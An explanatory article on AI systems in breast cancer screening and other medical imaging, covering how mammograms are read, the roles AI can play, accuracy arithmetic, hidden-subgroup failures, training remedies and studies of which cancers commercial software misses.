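# AI as adviser or decision-maker in breast cancer screening and other medical imaging: the evidence on rare and novel cases

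## How mammograms are read and where AI enters

Breast cancer screening uses routine X-rays of women without symptoms to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. A radiologist or other trained professional, called a reader, checks each X-ray image, or mammogram, for signs of cancer. In England, 2.15 million women aged 45 and over had a screening mammogram in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), and screening found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. Nearly every examination readers see is therefore normal, and many programmes are short of readers.

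Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for mammography mark suspicious spots and score each examination. On average they do well. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, cite a review of 16 studies in which AI outperformed radiologists in reading tests and roughly matched them on archived screening examinations. The software still misses some cancers. How much that matters depends on the software's role, which ranges from advising a person who looks at every image to deciding that no person needs to look.

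### The screening visit

The NHS in England first invites women for breast screening between the ages of 50 and 53, then every three years until they turn 71. The official leaflet, *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), describes an appointment of at most half an hour. A mammographer positions each breast on the machine, which squeezes it for a few seconds, and takes one X-ray from above and one from the side, making the standard set of four images. Two angles help because a mammogram shows a three-dimensional breast as a flat image. Overlapping layers of normal tissue can look like a lump from one direction, while a real lump should usually show from both.

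In England, two readers interpret each mammogram after the woman has gone home. The NHS's *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes this double reading mandatory. A clinic can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, though the paperwork sometimes reveals it. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides. This step can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed, because nobody refers that mammogram for discussion.

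Germany's screening programme works in a similar way. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through it, a little over half of them screened with AI support. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their examination discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled for more tests, 10 had a biopsy, and 6 were diagnosed with breast cancer.

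Being recalled is stressful, though most women who are recalled do not have cancer. English clinics aim to offer an assessment appointment within three weeks of the screening. According to the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), the appointment includes further imaging (usually more mammograms and an ultrasound scan), a physical examination and, if the abnormality warrants it, a needle biopsy. A team of specialists then reviews every biopsy result.

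A woman with a normal result waits three years for her next invitation. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose during that wait. The NHS guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024) puts the rate in England at about 3 per 1,000 women screened, compared with 9 per 1,000 found at screening. Reviewers go back to the old mammograms, looking at them first without the images taken at diagnosis so that hindsight doesn't bias them. In about 80% of cases they see no cancer on the earlier mammogram. In 13% they find changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in the remaining 7% most readers would have caught the cancer. These reviews take years to come in, so a programme that changes how it reads mammograms can learn within weeks about the extra cancers it finds, but learns much later about the ones it misses.

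### What a mammogram shows

Most readers in the United States, and many elsewhere, describe their findings with terms from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines the main signs.

A mass takes up space in three dimensions, bulges outward along at least part of its edge, and, if it is opaque to X-rays, is denser in the middle than at the rim. The edge matters a great deal, and a sharp outline is more reassuring than one with lines radiating from it, which radiologists call spiculated. Calcifications are specks of calcium. Many are harmless, such as those that form parallel tracks along blood vessels. The worrying ones are tiny and irregular, often under half a millimetre, especially when their alignment suggests they lie inside a milk duct.

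Two other signs are harder to identify. In architectural distortion, normal tissue looks pulled out of shape, but no definite mass is visible. An asymmetry is a patch of glandular-looking tissue in one breast that does not qualify as a mass. If it appears in only one view, it is often just overlapping normal tissue. If it is new or more conspicuous than before, readers have to take it seriously, which is one reason they want the woman's earlier mammograms beside the current ones.

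Glandular and fibrous tissue looks white on a mammogram, as do most cancers, while fat looks dark. A small mass is therefore easy to see in a fatty breast but can be hidden in a dense one. BI-RADS grades density from A, almost entirely fatty, to D, extremely dense. Grade C tissue "may obscure small masses", and grade D "lowers the sensitivity of mammography". About a third of the women in the German study had dense breasts, so the problem is common. Tomosynthesis, also called 3D mammography, reduces it by taking X-rays from several angles and combining them into a stack of thin slices, which lets a reader see past some of the overlapping tissue.

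The reader's conclusion goes into one of seven BI-RADS categories. Most of them carry an explicit range for the chance of cancer.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not stated | More images, or earlier ones for comparison |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Check again in six months, or continued surveillance |
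| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

### Measuring accuracy when cancer is uncommon

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or system flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free examinations that it leaves unflagged. People misinterpret both measures when the disease is uncommon.

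Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. A reader with 80% sensitivity finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. If the reader's specificity is 97%, they also flag 3% of the 9,940 women without cancer, so about 298 women come back for tests they did not need. Of the 346 women recalled, about one in seven has cancer. The German figure was similar, with 14.9% of recalls ending in a cancer diagnosis. Even at 97% specificity, false alarms outnumber detected cancers by about six to one because so few of the women screened have cancer.

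When the reader clears a woman, her chance of having cancer falls from 1 in 167 to about 1 in 800. That is real reassurance, though 12 of the women cleared do have cancer. Overall accuracy, the share of all examinations judged correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99.4% of the time.

An AI system scores each examination or spot on an image and flags those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate cancers from cancer-free cases, independent of any one threshold. It is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen cancer-free case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

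Transpara 2.1.0, a widely studied system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, shows how much the threshold matters. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the US, published its test results. They include an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and sensitivity at three thresholds. Applied to the same imaginary 10,000 women, the results would be as follows.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
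|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.4% | 58 | 2 | 2,982 |
| 80% | 95.2% | 57 | 3 | 1,988 |
| 97% | 80.8% | 48 | 12 | 298 |

The software and its AUC are the same in every row. A statement that "the AI finds 97% of cancers" means little without knowing how many healthy women it also flags. The test images came from both diagnostic clinics and screening, so the cancers may have been easier to spot than those in routine screening.

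### What the software takes in and gives out

A modern AI system receives the image files from the mammography machine, usually the same four views the reader sees. Its developers trained it on a large collection of mammograms with known outcomes: cancers proven by biopsy, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. Some newer systems also compare the current images with earlier ones. The software does not examine the woman. In England, if she mentions a lump or a bloody discharge at her appointment, the mammographer records it for the readers, who can recall her even if her mammogram looks normal.

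Transpara, whose output is typical, marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue spots, scores each mark from 1 to 100, and links marks that seem to show the same spot in different views. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. MammoScreen 5, from the French company Therapixel, scores each finding from 1 to 10, and the highest of these determines the examination's score (FDA, 2026). Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from South Korea, overlays a coloured heatmap on the suspicious area and gives each breast an abnormality score.

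An AI score ranks cases by suspicion on a scale set by the manufacturer, so an 8 out of 10 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of cancer. The regulator's wording encourages that reading, since it describes Transpara's scores as indicating "the likelihood that cancer is present". Lunit's default threshold is 0.1, and in the company's test, which the FDA (2026) also published, the software caught 82.4% of cancers at that setting, with 81.5% specificity. Those figures do not show that a breast scoring 0.1 has a 10% chance of cancer.

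Even a perfectly stable score would correspond to different probabilities of cancer in different populations. Transpara's test set of two-dimensional mammograms had 750 cancers among 5,730 examinations, about 13%, because a test needs plenty of cancers. At the strictest threshold in the table, roughly 80% of the examinations the software flagged in that set would be cancers, compared with 14% among the 10,000 hypothetical women. A manufacturer can convert scores into probabilities for one population, but has to check the conversion again wherever cancer is more or less common.

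### How much authority the AI has

In its more limited role, the AI shows its marks while the reader is looking at the images. Transpara and MammoScreen have US clearance for this use, and the reader can ignore their marks. For MammoScreen 5 the physician "remains the sole decision-maker", but the advice can still influence how the physician reads. In the German study, the software tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious as normal in the radiologists' worklist. The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with no tag. Some of the gap arises because normal examinations are quicker to read anyway. Some could also be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag anything, against the evidence.

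If the reader sees the AI's output only after an initial read, it cannot influence their first impression. US clearance for Lunit INSIGHT MMG requires the physician to complete an initial read before viewing the software's marks. The German software also had a version of this, called a "safety net". If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the location, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

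When AI replaces one of the two readers, its assessment counts as that reader's would. One person still reads every mammogram, and disagreements between that person and the software can go to consensus, as they would between two people. Schiaffino and colleagues think AI could at least partly replace one reader, but they add that nobody yet knows the best way to introduce it and that radiologists should remain free to overrule its findings.

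In triage, the AI's score determines how many readers, if any, see an examination. The Swedish MASAI trial sent low-risk examinations to one reader and high-risk ones to two. Ten Italian scientific societies have recommended the same kind of split, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. In the United States, some software called "triage" only moves suspicious examinations up the worklist, and a radiologist still reads all of them.

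An AI has the most authority in screening when it clears examinations that no person reads. In one such arrangement, called deferral, the AI decides the cases it classifies with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations that calculated the effect of sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. Human reading would have dropped by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a similar arrangement for Germany. Radiologists read the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal and found cancer in 45. Without those readings, the 45 women would have received a normal result.

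### Rare, novel and faint cancers

The software may have missed those 45 cancers for different reasons. A rare presentation is a form of disease that makes up a small share of the training data, so the system has had few examples to learn from. Published summaries rarely break down the training data, but test sets give an idea of the proportions. One of Transpara's subgroup tests contained 917 cancers that appeared as masses and only 52 that appeared as asymmetries.

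A novel presentation is a disease, patient group or image type that was absent from the training data. Novelty therefore depends on the system as much as on the patient. Breast implants, for example, are familiar to any experienced reader but novel to a program trained without such images. The same applies to images from a new model of X-ray machine. Manufacturers limit the problem by restricting which images their software accepts (MammoScreen 5 takes images from GE and Hologic machines), but restricting equipment does not help when a compatible image shows an unusual tumour.

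A faint cancer leaves almost no trace on the mammogram because it is small or lies behind dense tissue, even if it is of the most ordinary type, with thousands of examples in the training data. The 13% of English interval cancers with very subtle changes are faint in this sense. More training examples may help a system with a rare cancer, and examples of the right kind may make a novel one familiar, but training cannot recover detail that the X-ray did not record.

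An uncommon tumour can also be faint, but the two categories differ in how much a human reader can be expected to help. A faint cancer is hard for everyone to see, so a radiologist may well miss it after the AI has. An unfamiliar but conspicuous cancer could be obvious to a person and still get a low score from the AI, in which case it is missed because no person read the mammogram.

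## Why a good average score can hide failure on rare cases

An uncommon type of cancer has little influence on how an AI system learns or on the score its developers report, because training and scoring both average over many examples, few of which are of that type.

During training, the software scores each example, a formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the right answer, and the computer adjusts the software's internal settings to lower the average loss. Every example counts equally, so a type of case that makes up 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight, however dangerous it is. That share may not match how common the type is among patients. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a study of models that work from varying sets of medical tests, the weights depend on which tests doctors happened to order.

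### The arithmetic of an average

Sort the cancers into groups, and write p for each group's share of all cancers and s for the sensitivity within that group. Overall sensitivity is then a weighted sum:

overall sensitivity = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Suppose 95% of cancers are of common types, and the system finds 90% of them. The other 5% are of a rare type, and it finds 40% of those.

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875

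Overall sensitivity is 87.5%. If the system stopped finding the rare type altogether, that figure would drop only to 85.5%. Among 1,000 cancers, the system would miss 20 more, all of them in the 50 women with the rare type.

By the same sum, raising sensitivity for the common types by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the total. A developer would have to raise sensitivity for the rare type by 19 points to gain as much. Anyone who chooses between versions by overall score will therefore tend to pick the one that does slightly better on the common types.

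A system can miss every cancer in a group if the group's share of all cancers is no larger than the system's overall miss rate. A system with an overall sensitivity of 87.5% misses one in eight cancers, so it could miss every cancer in a group that makes up as much as one in eight of the total.

Imbalance can also lead standard training to produce a poor classifier when a much better one is available. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simple case in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They constructed data with two classes, each containing a common and a rare subtype, and considered software that separates the classes with a straight line. As the rare subtypes' share shrinks towards zero, standard training positions the line to separate the common subtypes, and accuracy on the worst-classified subtype also falls towards zero. A different training method can find a line that classifies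 nearly every case correctly, including the rare subtypes.

They distinguish imbalance from "inherent hardness", the error that even the best possible classifier would make because some images from different classes look too much alike. For mammograms, the distinction is similar to that between a rare cancer and a faint one.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Developers could report sensitivity for each group if they knew which cases belonged to it, but often nobody has recorded this. For example, an image may be labelled "lung cancer" with no record of whether the tumour is solid or whether it is near the centre or edge of the lung.

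In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup that is concealed by a good overall score. They proposed four causes (few examples, poor labels, faint features and misleading cues) and looked for them in bone and chest X-rays, with a radiologist supplying the missing subgroup labels.

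The hip fracture system had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% of those the radiologist described as subtle, which made up 6%. About seven of the roughly twelve fractures it missed were cervical. Rarity doesn't fully explain the misses, because subtrochanteric fractures, a little further down the bone, were rarer still and the system found 95.7% of them. There were only 29 of these, though, so that figure amounts to one miss.

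Software can also do badly on a large group of cases if their labels are wrong. MURA is a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. Software trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.91 overall. The AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative disease, which made up 43%. The signs of joint wear are also faint, so poor labels may not be the only cause.

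Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, in which case these errors do little harm. The errors could do more harm in breast screening. If both readers missed a cancer and the developers never learned of the later diagnosis, the mammogram would be labelled normal in the training set, and the software would learn to repeat the readers' mistake. Faint features are also a problem in mammography. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports a higher risk of misses where there was architectural distortion, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age.

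The most worrying experiment tested software for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the trapped air out, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The software's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. It had apparently learned to detect the drain. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the software did worst on the patients for whom an alert would have been useful.

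A similar problem occurs with skin images. Sohoni and colleagues studied a public collection in which 48% of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. A standard model had an overall AUC of 0.957, but this fell to 0.922 when the benign images had no patch and to 0.875 when they showed lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

Calcifications can be a similar shortcut in mammograms. Unlike a chest drain, they are a genuine sign of cancer, but a system that relies on them too heavily will miss cancers that appear only as a mass or a distortion. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary classifiers on two public collections and measured their accuracy on cases without calcifications. Accuracy was 69.8% for cancers in RSNA-Mammo and 45.6% for abnormal examinations in VinDr-Mammo.

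### Finding the hidden groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups in a test set. The most thorough is to list the subtypes in advance and have an expert label every test image, which is how they found the weakness on cervical fractures. A professional body could agree on a standard list. But this method misses any subtype that nobody thought to list, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. The labelling also takes a lot of expert time.

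A quicker method is an error audit, in which a radiologist reviews the cases the software got wrong and looks for what they have in common. A reviewer found the chest drain problem this way, after noticing how many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The audit depends on the reviewer recognising a pattern, and a subtype with three or four cases may be too small to show one.

The remaining option is to have a clustering program sort the images. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before scoring it, and the program can group images whose lists are similar. Sohoni and colleagues explain that this might work because two subgroups with the same distribution of these numbers would get the same distribution of scores. If the software does much worse on one subgroup, their distributions must differ to some extent.

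Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic form of clustering to find subgroups where a model makes more errors. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in a low-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. A reviewer would have found the problem from that difference. On the limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

More recent methods find larger gaps. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups and measured how accurately a model recognised an enlarged heart in each. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Breaking the results down by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, had not revealed any group with accuracy that low. In skin images, the same study found a group of 738 lesions that a model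 classified correctly only 5% of the time. Nearly all of the errors were false alarms, since 721 of those lesions were benign.

Clustering can miss the smallest groups, which are the most likely to contain a rare cancer. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering programs often overlooked small groups even when they were clearly separate from the rest, so they had to write their own procedure to recover them. The basic version described above considered only clusters of more than 100 images. Clusters are also unlabeled, so someone still has to look at the images and work out what they share.

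### Giving rare groups more weight

Once developers know the groups, they can change how much each one counts. With resampling, they draw training examples so that every group appears equally often. In the example above, the common and rare types would each count for half, so a system that finds 90% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones would score 65% instead of 87.5%. A one-point improvement on the rare type would then raise the score as much as a one-point improvement on the common types.

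Standard training minimises p₁L₁ + … + pₖLₖ, where pᵢ is group i's share of the training data and Lᵢ is its average loss. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises only the largest of L₁, …, Lₖ. In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high, so training puts more emphasis on whichever group is currently doing worst.

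Neither method creates new information about a rare disease. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used lung scans that included only five training examples from women with squamous cell carcinoma. Software trained repeatedly on the same five patients can memorise them without learning to recognise the disease in a new patient. When the dataset is small, the weights may also concentrate on a single difficult group, so the study adds a penalty that keeps them closer to equal. If that group is difficult because the disease is faint on the scans, extra weight will reduce accuracy on other groups with little benefit.

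Adjusting a model's training to reduce bias can do more harm than leaving it alone if the wrong groups are chosen. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets altered to contain a misleading cue. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was a pacemaker. The cue matched the correct answer in 95% of training examples for one sex and 80% for the other, but was useless in the test images.

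The models' accuracy differed between the sexes. In the four collections, balancing the training data across groups defined by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex, made results worse in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by cue and diagnosis together worked much better and also narrowed the original gap. The best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08.

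The design imitates a real case. A chest X-ray model did better for one sex than the other, and balancing the data by sex had not helped. Men and women in the collection had chest drains and heart-monitor wires at different rates, and when researchers balanced the test images for these devices, the gap disappeared. Alloula and colleagues conclude that developers who don't know the cause of a gap may do better to leave the training unchanged. That advice would leave developers without a fix for hidden groups, because nobody knows what causes their gaps.

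### Training without group labels

Several methods try to infer the groups and correct for them in one procedure. George, a method from Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ordinary model, clusters the images within each class by the model's internal numbers, and then trains a second model to do well on the worst cluster. George helped considerably on a standard test with photographs of birds, where most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, by improving results for birds on the less common background. It did not help on skin cancer images, and overall AUC fell. Worst-group training with the true subgroup labels brought no real improvement on these images either, so the limit was probably in the images themselves.

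Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, also cluster images by appearance, and they tested their method on mammograms and two collections of skin images. If a patient group consists of whole clusters, its average loss is a weighted average of those clusters' losses, so it can't be higher than the loss of the worst cluster. Improving the worst cluster therefore lowers the limit on the average loss of every such group. Real groups don't split neatly into whole clusters, though, and on the mammograms the clusters matched age groups only loosely.

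The gains over standard training are solid, but most came from the existing training method to which clustering was added. With ordinary demographic groups, that method already raised the worst group's AUC from 0.821 to 0.851, and clustering added the rest. The worst group in these figures is also defined by age, sex or skin type. A large cluster's average could still hide poor performance on a rare cancer.

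*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, software that estimates attributes such as age bracket or image quality from the image itself. A small set of images with recorded attributes is used to correct its confidence in those estimates, and other training methods can then use the estimated groups. CAPRA raised accuracy in the worst-performing group in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was a strong method for chest X-rays, which lost accuracy both overall and in its worst group.

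The table compares results before and after each remedy. "Before" means standard training in every row except CAPRA, where it means another method designed to protect weak groups.

| Remedy and images | Measure | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| George, birds (Sohoni and colleagues) | Accuracy | 63.3% → 76.2% | 97.3% → 95.7% |
| George, skin lesions needing biopsy (Sohoni and colleagues) | AUC | 0.875 → 0.876 | 0.957 → 0.927 |
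| Clustering by appearance, skin images and mammograms (Masroor and colleagues) | AUC | 0.821 → 0.869 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| CAPRA, retinal photographs (Li and colleagues) | Accuracy, with diagnoses weighted equally in the overall figure | 66.9% → 79.0% | 84.6% → 86.0% |
| CAPRA, chest X-rays (Li and colleagues) | Same as above | 77.7% → 74.5% | 89.5% → 81.0% |

CAPRA's worst-group figures leave out groups with too few cases to measure reliably. This is statistically sensible, but it means the figures don't cover the rarest patients.

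Ghosh and colleagues report the largest gains for mammography. Their method retrieves sentences that match the images a classifier gets right more closely than the images it gets wrong. From these sentences, a large language model suggests what the classifier may be relying on. The method then checks each suggestion against the images and retrains the classifier's final layer on balanced data. Accuracy on cancers without calcifications in RSNA-Mammo rose from 69.8% to 76.4%, compared with 72.3% for worst-group training. On abnormal examinations without calcifications in VinDr-Mammo, it rose from 45.6% to 82.5%, compared with 67.1%.

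These results suggest that a classifier can learn much more about cancers without calcifications than it does under standard training. But the sentences for the mammograms came from templates covering a fixed set of findings, such as masses, distortions and calcifications, so the language model was unlikely to suggest a sign that no template mentioned. Retraining to protect one group can also increase errors in others, and Ghosh and colleagues say earlier remedies had this problem.

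### Adding rare cases

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples, but this is slow. A type that makes up 1% of the cancers found at screening would supply about 190 cases a year across England. A type ten times rarer would supply about 19, spread over many clinics. Examples are also scarce for age groups outside routine screening. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) attributes its model's weak results in women under 40 partly to limited data.

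Developers can also simulate examples. In *T-SYNTH* (2025), FDA scientists Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues built digital breasts, grew simulated tumours inside them and calculated what an X-ray machine would record. They chose the size of each tumour (5, 7 or 9 mm), its density and the density of the breast, so they could produce as many small tumours in dense breasts as they wanted. Adding these images to a limited set of patient images could improve detection on patient images.

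The more common approach is to train a generative model on real mammograms and have it produce new ones. *Joint Holistic and Lesion Controllable Mammogram Synthesis via Gated Conditional Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that synthetic images raised one classifier's AUC from 0.663 to 0.701 and another's from 0.656 to 0.682. The test set had 104 cases, and each classifier got about four more of them right. The second classifier got slightly worse on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. These figures also don't measure performance on rare cancers in particular.

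Wiedeman and colleagues point out a further weakness of generative models, which learn what tumours look like from the same collection that lacked the rare ones and so may reproduce the gap they were supposed to fill. A physics simulation avoids this, but its designers must know enough about a tumour to simulate it. Varying the size and density of a simulated mass, for example, produces no examples of cancers that form no mass.

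None of these remedies works for a group that nobody has sampled. With no examples, the group contributes no loss for a larger weight to multiply. Worst-group training can only select from groups in the training data, and a clustering program can only divide up the images it receives. The software will still score a mammogram showing an unsampled type of cancer. How high it scores depends on how closely the cancer resembles those in the training data, and a test set without that type cannot measure how well the software detects it.

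## Which breast cancers AI misses

Radiologists have run commercial AI systems on thousands of proven breast cancers and recorded which ones the software missed. Most of the missed cancers were of common kinds: small, hidden by dense tissue or not yet invasive. The evidence on rare types is much weaker because even the largest studies include only a few cases of each.

### Misses among 1,097 invasive cancers

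In a 2025 study in *Radiology*, Ok Hee Woo, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University ran the AI software Lunit INSIGHT MMG on mammograms from 1,082 women with invasive breast cancer, which has grown beyond the duct or lobule where it started. A cancer counted as detected only if the software marked its location. The software missed 154 of the 1,097 cancers, or 14%, according to Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. Earlier studies had put the miss rate for all breast cancers, including non-invasive ones, at about 19.4%, according to ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases*.

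Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the AI had missed judged 95 of the 154 misses "actionable", meaning visible enough to justify further tests. Readers attributed 56 of those 95 misses to overlying dense tissue, 22 to an unusual location, 12 to architectural distortion and 5 to faint, shapeless calcifications. The unusual locations were most often the fat behind the glandular tissue and the area under the areola, according to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*.

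Dense tissue did not hide these 56 cancers. One was a spiculated mass, 1.1 cm across, in a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms. All three radiologists called it suspicious, but the software scored it too low to mark.

The team also compared molecular types, which doctors use to choose treatment. The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors, and 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack both hormone receptors and large amounts of the protein HER2. It missed only 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. Song says in *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that hormone-receptor-positive cancers make up about 70% of all breast cancers. The software therefore missed the most common type most often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of training examples caused most of the misses.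 Song's explanation is that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications and triple-negative ones tend to be bulkier, while hormone-receptor-positive cancers look subtler.

The missed cancers were also at an earlier stage. *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025) reports that 81.8% of them measured 2 cm or less, compared with 61% of those the software found, and 18.2% had spread to the lymph nodes in the armpit, compared with 31.1%. The women whose cancers were missed were about five years younger on average.

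Radiologists had also missed about a third of these 154 cancers, so they caught roughly 100 that the software did not. More than 70% of the women in the study had dense breasts, compared with about a third in the German screening programme, so dense tissue may explain fewer of the misses elsewhere. The study tested only one product and excluded non-invasive cancers, which were AI's biggest weakness in a larger American test.

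### A test on 163,449 examinations

In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit's tomosynthesis software on 163,449 screening examinations from four Emory University hospitals. Lunit helped pay for the study and employs three of its authors. The main analysis included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 1,368 in all, so the software could at best equal the radiologists on them. The software received only the current images, while the radiologists may have had earlier ones for comparison.

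At Emory, the software's AUC was 0.91, close to the 0.93 in the validation results the FDA published, but sensitivity was lower (73% instead of 86%) and specificity was higher (93% instead of 84%). The software apparently separated cancers from other examinations almost as well as in the validation but gave lower scores, so at the manufacturer's threshold it flagged a smaller share of both cancers and healthy women.

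Results varied much more by type of cancer than by race or age. An examination can appear in several rows of this table.

| Cancers | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,368 | 73% |
| Invasive | 914 | 83% |
| Non-invasive | 454 | 55% |
| With a mass | 236 | 85% |
| With architectural distortion | 214 | 83% |
| With an asymmetry | 538 | 78% |
| With calcifications | 627 | 66% |
| In extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% |

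This software did worst on non-invasive cancers, although its training data included plenty of them. Most non-invasive cancers are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), meaning the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. DCIS is not rare. Lunit trained the software on about 160,000 examinations, of which 29% showed cancer, and 78% of those cancers were invasive. That leaves roughly 10,000 examinations with non-invasive cancer.

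The low figure for calcifications is largely the same problem, because 89% of the non-invasive cancers had them. The software missed 44% of non-invasive cancers with calcifications but 17% of invasive cancers with them, no more than it missed among invasive cancers in general. Many of those invasive cancers probably also showed a mass or an asymmetry that the software could detect instead. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suggest that tomosynthesis may show tiny calcifications less clearly than ordinary mammography does, in which case the images would explain some of the misses.

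This also helps explain why the Emory results differ from the Korean ones, in which calcifications seemed to make cancers easier to find. The Korean team studied only invasive cancers and used two-dimensional images.

The Emory team reports more misses among tubular, papillary and mucinous cancers, three uncommon invasive types, but warns that the numbers are too small to draw conclusions about subtypes. The team also counted 215 different combinations of race, ethnicity, breast density, cancer subtype and main imaging findings among the 1,368 cancers, an average of about six cancers per combination. Groups that small make hidden stratification hard to rule out, even in one of the largest collections available.

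### Lobular cancer as a test case

Invasive lobular cancer, which starts in the milk-producing glands, makes up about 10–15% of breast cancers. It is uncommon enough to test whether AI struggles with less familiar types, while still providing enough cases for useful statistics. But it is also faint on mammograms. *Breast Radiologists' Perceptions on the Detection and Management of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* explains that its cells grow in single file and may barely disturb the surrounding tissue. The cancer often appears as a slight distortion or pale asymmetry, sometimes in only one view, and usually without calcifications.

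*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* (Arce, Vijay and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first study of AI to focus on lobular cancer. The researchers, who had no outside funding, tested CureMetrix's cmAssist software on 153 lobular tumours at the University of Florida. The software marked 80% of the tumours, including all 34 that appeared as calcifications. It also put an average of 3.9 false marks on each mammogram, so it may have marked a few of the tumours by chance.

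A team at Massachusetts General Hospital presented a larger study in April 2026, using Genius AI Detection 2.0 from the American company Hologic. *Can Adjunctive AI Enhance DBT Detection of Invasive Lobular Cancer?* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists alone had found 184 of 224 cancers (82.1%) and missed 40. The software located 16 of those 40, which raises sensitivity to 89.3% if a cancer counts as found when either the radiologist or the software found it. The software also located 88.6% of the 184, so on its own it found about 80% of all the cancers.

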